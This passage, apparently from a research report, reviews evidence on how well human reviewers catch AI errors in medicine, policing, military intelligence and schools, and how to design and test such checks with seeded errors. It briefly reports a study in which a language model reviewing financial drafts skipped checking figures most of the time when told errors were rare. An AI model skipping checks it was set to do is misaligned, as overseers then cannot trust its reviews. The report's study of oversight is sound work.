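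| Block | AI's errors in ten recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One false alarm | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | Three false alarms, one miss | 60% | Better than the AI, worse than people unaided |
| 3 | Three false alarms, two misses | 50% | Better than the AI, worse than people unaided |
| 4 | Five false alarms, five misses | 0% | 58% |

In the last block, the sound and its picture on the screen came from different recordings, which was an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

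When the AI was most accurate, participants using it were less accurate than the AI alone. Once it began to fail, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than if they had ignored it. The figures for unaided accuracy come from the half of participants who classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer. Their first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so tiredness or harder recordings cannot explain the decline.

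In the last block, every AI answer was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a participant who answered correctly had caught an error. Participants caught 58% of the errors, when they would have caught about 50% by guessing at random.

The first block lets us estimate how often people change right answers to wrong ones. The AI got nine recordings right and one wrong, and participants finished at 81%. They must have changed about 10% of the right answers if nobody caught the AI's error, and about 21% if everybody did. If they caught 58% of errors in this block too, their false-correction rate was about 16%, compared with the 0.1% used in the worked example for the decision rule and the 1% used there as a bad case. At those catch and false-correction rates, a check removes more errors than it adds only when the system is wrong more than about one time in five.

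Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed the decline.

The experiment also tested a popular remedy, making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. It did not help, although Green had mentioned promising results from this approach. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap in a single block could be due to chance, so the result is stronger evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

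Several features of the experiment limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results, and on average they rated their skill at listening to hearts as moderate. The blocks always came in the same order, and the AI's accuracy fell sharply within 40 recordings, whereas a real system might decline slowly or fail only occasionally. Because the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, the researchers could not separate the effect of the pictures from that of the wrong answers. Schlicker and colleagues expect oversight to be harder in a clinic, where doctors are tired and short of time, although doctors there, unlike the participants, can order another test.

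### Radiologists given wrong advice

An older experiment found lower catch rates. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had written. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the results by experience.

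| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the advice was right | Right ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience greatly affected the radiologists' accuracy when the advice was wrong, but hardly affected it when the advice was right. A hospital that measured its radiologists' accuracy while the system was working well would therefore learn little about which of them could catch its errors. The drop in each row overstates the harm of wrong advice compared with no advice, because right advice probably raised the figures in the middle column. The readings also did not affect patients, and real products are seldom wrong as often as the advice in this study, which was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

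A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to mark something. In an eye-tracking study that the same review describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. If the result holds up, reviewers who are relied on to find what a system overlooked may find less than they would have without it.

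Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. One group received suggestions with serious deliberate errors in three of the cases, and reasoned less accurately than the group that received the model's ordinary suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

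### Physicians who could see the outcomes

Reviewers might learn to distrust a bad system if they saw how each case turned out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The drug's effect was the same in both groups, so the labels were useless.

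In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians): share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
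| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 70 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians): share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 68 | 47 | 0 for both |

The physicians' own choices could make the false labels look true. In the first experiment, a typical physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who remembered only that more of the "highly sensitive" patients got better would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference came entirely from who received the drug. To detect the error, the physician had to compare recovery among the treated patients in each group. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who gave the drug to more of the "low sensitivity" patients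 also rated the drug as more effective for that group, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

No single physician could fairly be expected to be sure that the labels were worthless. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, recovery rates would differ by 15 percentage points or more about three times in ten by chance alone. But each group would have the higher rate equally often, so chance can't explain why the average ratings differed by almost 20 points.

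Trusting the labels may also have been sensible at first. The disease was new to the physicians, nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications. The experiments also don't show that AI labels are especially persuasive, because no group received labels from a person. An earlier version with members of the public, which did not attribute the labels to AI, found the same pattern. Only the first experiment measured the physicians' attitudes to AI, and these did not predict how often they gave the drug.

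Feedback alone did not expose the fault, which is worrying for human checks. A benefits office that mostly investigates flagged claims could be misled in the same way.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring is the pull that a first answer exerts on later judgements. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The pupil had four answers right and deserved 8 in one version, and had one right and deserved 2 in the other. This is an unusually clear case of anchoring, because the teachers could work out the fair mark from the labels. The suggested 5 was three points from the fair mark in both versions, and the teachers' own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from it on average, depending on the version and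 on who had supposedly suggested the 5.

Some of that distance may be deliberate. Several teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties or a pupil's home life when they mark, and a teacher who gives a struggling pupil 4 instead of 2 may be acting out of kindness. Kindness is a weaker explanation for the pupil who deserved 8, since it would have raised the mark.

In the heart-sound experiment, many participants who judged before seeing the machine's answer still gave up right answers, so anchoring on the machine's answer was not the whole problem. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants lost confidence in themselves before they lost trust in the AI. Their confidence in their unaided answers fell from block to block, even though those answers were no less accurate. This drop was clear by the third block, while trust in the AI dropped clearly only by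 the fourth. Both drops were small, at about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

Self-doubt was a reasonable response to what participants had read. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds and believes that the AI is right about 96%. If the two disagree, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the AI is right is:

(0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86

A doctor who considers each disagreement by itself should therefore defer to the AI. The sign that the AI has failed is how often the two disagree. A 96% accurate system would disagree with this doctor on about two recordings in ten, and a system that is always wrong would disagree on about eight. Someone has to count the disagreements to notice the difference, and people concentrating on the recording in front of them may not. The same calculation shows why it is dangerous to quote a vendor's accuracy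 figure to reviewers. If the figure is outdated, it gives them a good reason to reject their own correct judgements.

Reviewers are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When people seldom find anything, they stop looking sooner.

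Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped known cancer cases into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Radiologists missed 30% of these cases, but they missed 12% when the same cases appeared in a test set where half the women had cancer.

These experiments measured how often people miss objects and tumours, so they apply to a machine's errors only by analogy. If the analogy holds, improving a system makes its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. Suppose reviewers catch 84% of errors when a tenth of the outputs are wrong and 70% when one in a hundred is, as they did with the tools. Among 10,000 outputs, they would catch 840 errors in the first case and 70 in the second, so a tenfold drop in the system's error rate would cut the benefit of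 the check twelvefold.

Because the other experiments all used far more errors than a good system would make, the prevalence effect alone should make catch rates lower in real work than in the laboratory. Other differences could raise them, such as real consequences for patients and access to more information, so nobody can say whether the laboratory figures are too high or too low, or by how much.

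Skill may also decline when a machine does part of the work. The study of endoscopists mentioned in connection with Bainbridge covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the procedures done in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI system, and in 22.4% of those done in the three months after. Differences in patients or season could explain the drop, so it is an early warning, not proof, that using AI weakens doctors' skill. A reviewer's unaided skill limits how many of the machine's errors they can catch, even if they give its answer no weight.

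### Correcting the wrong things

A reviewer who distrusts the system can do as much damage as one who trusts it too much. The clearest evidence here is the first block of the heart-sound experiment, where participants changed at least a tenth of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. They had no special reason to distrust the system, because they had just read that it was 96% accurate. When they heard something different from what the AI reported, they relied on their own hearing, which was usually wrong in the first block but right in the last.

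People can also correct some errors more readily than others. Goulas and colleagues told half the teachers in their study that the suggested mark came from a colleague, and the other half that it came from an AI grading system. The pupil's work and the suggested mark were the same for both groups.

| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
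|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the mark came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers; the simple averages differ by 0.2 points. When the mark was too lenient, believing it came from an AI made no clear difference. The check therefore helps a pupil underrated by the machine less than one underrated by a human colleague, and an overall catch rate would not show this. Green's judges had a similar bias towards severity, often overriding recommendations to release defendants.

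The cause of this effect is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers' belief that a harsh AI grader is competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the AI was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their marks. The effect seemed strongest among younger, more highly educated and more technically confident teachers, but the differences were too uncertain to justify choosing reviewers by age or training. Each teacher marked only one exercise, and the marks affected no real pupils.

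Some of the deference in these experiments is not specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI or a human expert. The teachers also left a large part of a colleague's error uncorrected. Replacing the AI with a junior employee whose work also needs checking would not necessarily help reviewers catch more errors.

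### When people and AI beat the better of the two

A person who checks a system's output can improve on it and still do worse than they would have done alone, in which case the combination falls short of synergy. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for synergy in 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

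When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to outperform either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Combinations also did worse at making decisions, such as classifying an image, than at creating something, such as writing text, although few of the experiments tested creation. Most human checks on narrow systems are decisions, and organisations usually buy a system because it does the job well, so the typical check takes place under the conditions that produced the worst results. Vinas and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that people and AI together outperform either alone, which is true only under the more favourable conditions.

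Simple arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the person and the AI make mistakes independently. The person has to choose between their answers only when they disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. The pair is more accurate than the better of the two only if the person chooses well enough in those cases.

| AI's accuracy alone | Person's accuracy alone | How often they disagree | Share of disagreements the person must settle correctly |
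|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 44% | More than 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 32% | More than 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 26% | More than 69% |
| 99% | 80% | 21% | More than 96% |

In the third row, for example, only the AI is right in 18% of all cases and only the person is right in 8%. Always siding with the AI settles 18 of every 26 of these disagreements correctly, or 69%, so the person has to choose correctly more often than that to improve on the AI. Choosing slightly better than at random is enough when the two are about equally accurate, but to improve on a 99% accurate system, the person has to know almost exactly when it has failed, which usually requires evidence the system lacked.

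The heart-sound results fit only half of the pattern. In the first block, the AI alone was more accurate than participants using it, as Vaccaro and colleagues would predict. In the later blocks, people were more accurate than the AI, so combining the two should have improved accuracy, but the combination did worse than people alone. This is possibly because participants still believed the system was 96% accurate. Reviewers who are more accurate than the AI may improve the combined result only if they know they are more accurate.

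*Augmentation or erosion*, a later synthesis of nine studies selected from a literature search in the summer of 2026, points to how easily a person can verify the output. AI helped doctors most in bounded visual tasks. For example, in a randomised trial with 685 patients, endoscopists found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when an AI system marked suspicious spots on the screen, and in 40.4% without it. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it shows that AI helped the doctors, but not that doctors with AI did better than the AI would have alone.

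The review contrasts this with a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed complicated written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, those who could not scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have scored below the model because they asked it poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

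The review hypothesizes that an endoscopist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A single author chose the review's studies. The hypothesis fits the earlier contrast between checking a transcript and checking a prediction about a defendant. However, the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could also look at the scans, and most still made errors. Being able to look is therefore not enough when what the reviewer sees is ambiguous.

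### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from an AI chatbot and was wrong. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and a check caught the error only at the last moment.

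Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Officials called off the operation after taking a closer look at the underlying intelligence, when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

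The chatbot was a general-purpose system, but the analyst used it for a bounded question with a checkable answer. Although many people could have questioned the report as it circulated, its familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work, and readers had no obvious sign that a machine had identified the cargo. The chatbot had misinterpreted its sources, so rereading the report would not have revealed the mistake. The officials found it by going back to those sources, and a reviewer would catch a false sentence in an AI scribe's note the same way.

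Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's account does not explain exactly how the error came to light. Keating considers the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but nobody has published what the analyst thought or checked. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

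The account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Nobody can calculate a catch rate from one error that officials happened to catch. Similar reports on less dramatic subjects may have circulated without anyone rechecking the sources, since few would have caused aircraft to take off and given officials a reason to look again. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

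## Designing the check and testing it

Reviewers in experiments often miss a machine's errors, but the researchers decided what those reviewers could see, how long they had and whether they could look anything up. An organisation makes the same decisions when it sets up a check, and some of those decisions make an error impossible to catch, however careful the reviewer is.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

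Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer must meet four conditions to reduce risk reliably. Causal power means the reviewer can change what happens. Epistemic access means they can recognise a risk and know what would avert it. Self-control means they can decide on an action and carry it through, which an exhausted person may not manage. Fitting intentions means they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the interests of everyone affected.

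On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A reviewer who could not have seen or stopped an error is therefore not to blame for it, even if the organisation has made them formally answerable.

The conditions rest on philosophical argument and older research, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough. To judge a real check, someone has to turn the conditions into questions they can answer by observation.

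| Condition | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | When the reviewer rejects an output, does the action stop? | Reject some test outputs and follow each one to the end |
| Epistemic access | Could a careful reviewer tell that the output is wrong? | Give experts the same materials, some known errors and unlimited time, and count what they find |
| Self-control | Can the reviewer stay attentive for a whole shift? | Compare catch rates early and late in the shift, and on quiet and busy days |
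| Fitting intentions | Does rejecting an output cost the reviewer anything? | Compare the time, paperwork and complaints that follow a rejection with those that follow an approval |

The second test is worth doing first because if experts with unlimited time find only half of the errors, training and rest won't get ordinary reviewers much above half.

### Who reviews

The natural choice of checker is someone who can do the job without the machine. When the AI's advice was wrong in the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time in those cases, so hiring experts is not enough.

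Training might help, especially if reviewers practise on the system's actual mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later, but they also note that training has had inconsistent benefits. The seeded-error test described below can show whether a particular course has worked.

A reviewer's other duties can also interfere with oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager can't do both well. A benefits officer with a target for closing cases has a similar conflict, since every rejected output keeps a case open.

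Giving the check to someone with no stake in the result avoids a conflict of interest, but that person may know less about the case. An outside auditor, for example, won't have examined the patient as the treating doctor has. A hospital could have the treating doctor check each output and an outsider audit a sample. Whichever arrangement it chooses, it has to name the people responsible. Gaube and colleagues include deliberate assignment in their definition of oversight because people do not take on the job by accident.

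### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers need something to compare the output with. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about lawyers who draft documents with AI, explains why the output alone isn't enough to catch some errors. A lawyer can look up a citation and discover that the case does not exist. But if the draft leaves out a case that should decide the matter, nothing in the text points to the gap, and the lawyer can find it only by repeating the research.

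The same difference applies to medical notes. A reviewer can catch an invented allergy by checking the recording for it. To catch an omitted one, they have to listen to the recording without knowing what to listen for. A required allergy field makes some omissions visible as blanks, although the system could still enter "none".

Giving people more material to check with does not always help. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with Australian government staff who compare faces for a living. When the software gave them longer lists of possible matches, they found the right person less often and picked the wrong one more often.

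Many designers add explanations, such as a box around the part of a scan that led to an alarm. These can save the reviewer time by showing where to look. They help less when the system misses something, because there is nothing to mark. With AI prompts, the breast-screening readers described earlier found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. An explanation can also accurately describe how the system reached a wrong answer. Explanations are most useful when the reviewer can test them, for instance by opening the payslip cited as evidence.

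Designers can also display the system's uncertainty. Sterz and colleagues report mixed results for confidence scores, and a badly calibrated score could make a reviewer trust the wrong outputs. They describe conformal prediction as a more promising approach. The system offers a set of possible answers, and the method guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could give any answer.

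With a 95% guarantee, the right answer may be missing from up to 5% of the sets, and a reviewer who must choose from the set can't correct those errors. Letting the reviewer reject the whole set would make it possible to correct them, but might also bring back some of the mistakes that the restriction prevented.

A second AI system can help a reviewer check output, but it can also mislead them. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports a study by researchers at Stanford University and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI answers for problems such as factual errors and bias. Overall accuracy was similar with and without help. People working alone were right 62.5% of the time, and people with one of two AI assistants were right 61.7% or 64.5% of the time. But where the AI was wrong, people working alone caught 36.7% of the mistakes,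 while people with AI help caught only 20.6%. The assistants improved accuracy on the other cases enough to hide this loss, so anyone testing such a tool should report the catch rate separately from overall accuracy.

### Whether the reviewer judges first

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may notice mainly the evidence that supports it. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which making people think about a case for a while before deciding partly countered this effect, but also made them less willing to accept the system. In the heart-sound experiment, however, judging before seeing the machine's answer brought no benefit. It also takes more work, because the reviewer has to do the whole job instead of looking over a finished answer.

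Having reviewers judge a case before they see the system's answer produces useful records, even if it doesn't improve the final answer. A sudden rise in disagreements between reviewers and the system may mean the system has failed, and a computer can count the disagreements and raise an alarm. If reviewers see the system's answer first, some of these disagreements are never recorded. If it isn't practical for reviewers to judge every case first, they could do so for one case in twenty.

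### How long the reviewer has

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that marked student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answers that the AI tended to mark too generously, or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops explored how people experienced the work, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors.

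*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much extra checking helps an AI reviewer catch errors. A language model reviewed financial drafts, each containing either no error or one wrong figure. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up only one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. But when the researchers told it that only 2% of the drafts contained an error, it skipped checking about three-quarters of the time.

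The experiment tested a model, and people may be more or less conscientious. Still, the model's behaviour was reasonable, since looking something up usually isn't worth the reviewer's effort when errors are rare. If the organisation wants reviewers to look anyway because errors could harm others, it has to require the step and allow time for it.

The simplest way to decide how long a check should take is to time several reviewers doing the whole check properly, including opening the source and correcting any errors. If that takes five minutes, a reviewer with six hours a day can check 72 outputs. If 150 arrive in a day, the organisation can hire another reviewer or choose which outputs to have checked, but asking one person to check them all means accepting a weaker check. A compulsory minimum time is unlikely to help. In one of the face-matching experiments that Argueta and colleagues review,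 faster judgements were more accurate, probably because easy cases take less time.

### Whether a second person decides independently

Two reviewers catch more errors than one, but usually fewer than you would expect from multiplying their miss rates. Suppose each misses 25% of errors. If their misses were unrelated, about 6% of errors would get past both. But suppose half of the errors are easy, and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard, and each misses 45%. Each reviewer still misses 25% overall, but about 10% of errors get past both, because they tend to miss the same ones.

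*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that write and test software. The reasoning comes from older research on software reliability, including an experiment in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ghanem concludes that independence has to be measured for each pair of checkers, because it can't be inferred from an organisation chart. A person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine.

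Police have treated photo lineups as a check on face-recognition software, and the results show that a second opinion can add almost nothing. The software compares a picture of the culprit, usually from a security camera, with a gallery of photographs and finds the most similar faces. An officer may then show a witness a lineup of one of those people and five others, called fillers. If the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery, the software still finds the innocent person who looks most like the culprit. The witness, looking for the face that best fits their memory of the culprit, may well choose that person because of the same resemblance.

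Argueta and colleagues tested this with lineups based on eight men. Some lineups contained the man whose face participants had learned from photographs. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the most similar stranger from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 pictures, and kept the same five fillers. The larger the gallery, the more likely participants were to pick the stranger, and the more confident they were in their mistake. Police galleries hold from tens of millions to more than 70 billion images, so they may contain much closer lookalikes.

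All the photographs were mugshots of Black men, and participants had not witnessed a crime. The best match, a stranger, also looked more like the real man than the fillers did, which made him stand out. Police could choose more similar fillers, but then witnesses would find it harder to recognise a guilty suspect.

A witness's identification is weaker evidence of guilt when the suspect is a lookalike. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the suspect is guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt to 60%. If they would pick an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, being picked raises a lookalike's chance of guilt only to about 27%, though the witness may sound just as certain.

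In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for shoplifting, the second opinion was weaker still. Argueta and colleagues report that the examiner chose the ninth candidate on a list of 243 possible matches. Police then showed a lineup to a security guard who had not seen the theft, according to an account published by Michigan Public (2020). The guard had only watched the security footage that police already had, so the software, the examiner and the guard all relied on the same images.

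Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the detective never checked where Williams was during the theft, and that Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit. Checking his location would have been a real check, unlike the lineup, because an innocent man's location doesn't depend on how much he looks like the thief.

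A genuine eyewitness can make the same mistake. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for robbery and carjacking, after the victim picked her photograph from a lineup. The victim had not described the culprit as pregnant. According to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*, police held Woodruff for 11 hours and she was cleared a month later. Police leaders defended the facial recognition software and blamed a detective's handling of the lineup. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief supporting her lawsuit that an identification based only on a face search is inherently suggestive, so better handling might not have been enough.

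Detroit has since changed its rules under a settlement with Williams, which is attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each face match before investigators receive it. Investigators need an independent and reliable reason to suspect someone before holding a lineup, and the officer running it must not know who the suspect is. To arrest someone identified by a match and a lineup, police need further evidence, such as phone location data or DNA.

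Requiring further evidence probably protects people most. Two examiners can make the same mistake about the same blurred picture, which is also a weakness of the EU's two-person rule for biometric identification. But evidence that the suspect's phone was in another city counts against the match no matter how similar the faces are. Argueta and colleagues note that an Indiana law in force since 2026 also bars police from holding a lineup after a face match unless they have other evidence against the suspect. They think such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

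### Who can stop the action

On 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, although reviewers had already found that he was not armed. Omnilert, an AI system that the county's schools use to search camera images for guns, had raised an alert about him when he was holding a bag of crisps. The table follows the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025).

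| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

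By catch rate, the check worked perfectly. The reviewers had the right skills, saw the image and reached the right answer within two minutes. But their cancellation stopped only the official route to the police, in which the safety office calls them after confirming an alert. The system had also sent the unreviewed alert to other staff "for awareness", and any of them could call the police directly.

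The Banner reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident and found that fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, played the video and enlarged the picture, but did not notice the message cancelling the alert until after the police had searched the grounds. The inspector general concluded that zooming in on a phone screen could cause someone to overlook the cancellation.

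The principal's call was an understandable response to what looked like a gun, but the principal didn't know that someone else had already made a decision about the alert. Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police, so an unreviewed alert was weak evidence of a gun.

The district accepted the inspector general's recommendations to reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Reducing the number of recipients seems the most reliable of these, because training depends on a frightened person remembering the procedure. If only reviewers received an alert until they had confirmed it, the principal would have had nothing to report. In a real shooting, though, this would delay the warning to people in the building by a minute or two. The district could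 instead keep the early warnings and have the police call the safety office on the way to the school. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked with the police, so the department could already have found out about the cancellation.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. The reviewers' cancel button cancelled the alert but did not stop everything the alert had triggered. An organisation can test for this problem with a drill in which it sends a false alert, has the reviewers cancel it, and checks whether anyone still acts on it. The police should know about the drill beforehand.

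Reviewers who have no real choice may also see their job differently. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those with one. This doesn't show that they paid less attention, but it is a reason to doubt that making a powerless reviewer formally responsible will make them more careful.

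### Testing the check with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known wrong output that a tester places among real ones. The tester then counts how many the reviewers correct. The method has four steps:

1. Collect wrong outputs for which the right answer is certain.
2. Scatter them among ordinary outputs, about as thinly as real errors occur.
3. Keep a hidden list of them, and make sure that none can take effect even if the reviewer approves it.
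4. Count the seeded errors that reviewers correct, and also the correct outputs that they spoil.

If an approved seed could reach a patient or a claimant despite the third step, the organisation should use closed cases instead. The second step matters because of the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A test with many errors will therefore make the check look better than it is. With one seed per 100 outputs, 60 seeds require 6,000 outputs, which is 30 days' work for a reviewer who reads 200 a day.

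Suppose reviewers catch 45 of the 60 seeds. The catch rate is 75%, but another 60 seeds might have given a different result. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range from about 63% to 84%, which is often precise enough. In the worked example for the decision rule, the break-even error rate is 0.22% if the catch rate is 63% and 0.17% if it is 84%. If the system is wrong 0.5% of the time, the check is worthwhile either way. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many seeds.

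The results are much less precise for individual reviewers. If six people share the 60 seeds and one of them catches seven out of ten, that person's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Ranking staff by these figures would mostly reward luck and give reviewers a reason to look for seeds instead of real errors.

Testing for false corrections takes far more cases, because even a low rate does a lot of damage. To show that reviewers spoil fewer than 0.1% of correct outputs, a tester has to track about 3,000 outputs known to be correct and find that reviewers changed none, according to the rule of three.

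There is also a test that needs no seeds at all. Reviewers cannot have corrected more errors than the number of changes they made, so:

catch rate ≤ share of outputs changed ÷ error rate

Suppose 2% of a system's outputs are wrong and reviewers change 0.2%. In 10,000 outputs, that means 200 errors and 20 changes, so even if every change corrected an error, reviewers caught only a tenth of the errors. Most organisations could get the number of changes from their records in an afternoon. The error rate must come from a random sample of outputs as they were before review, because if only the errors reviewers reported were counted, reviewers would seem to have caught every error.

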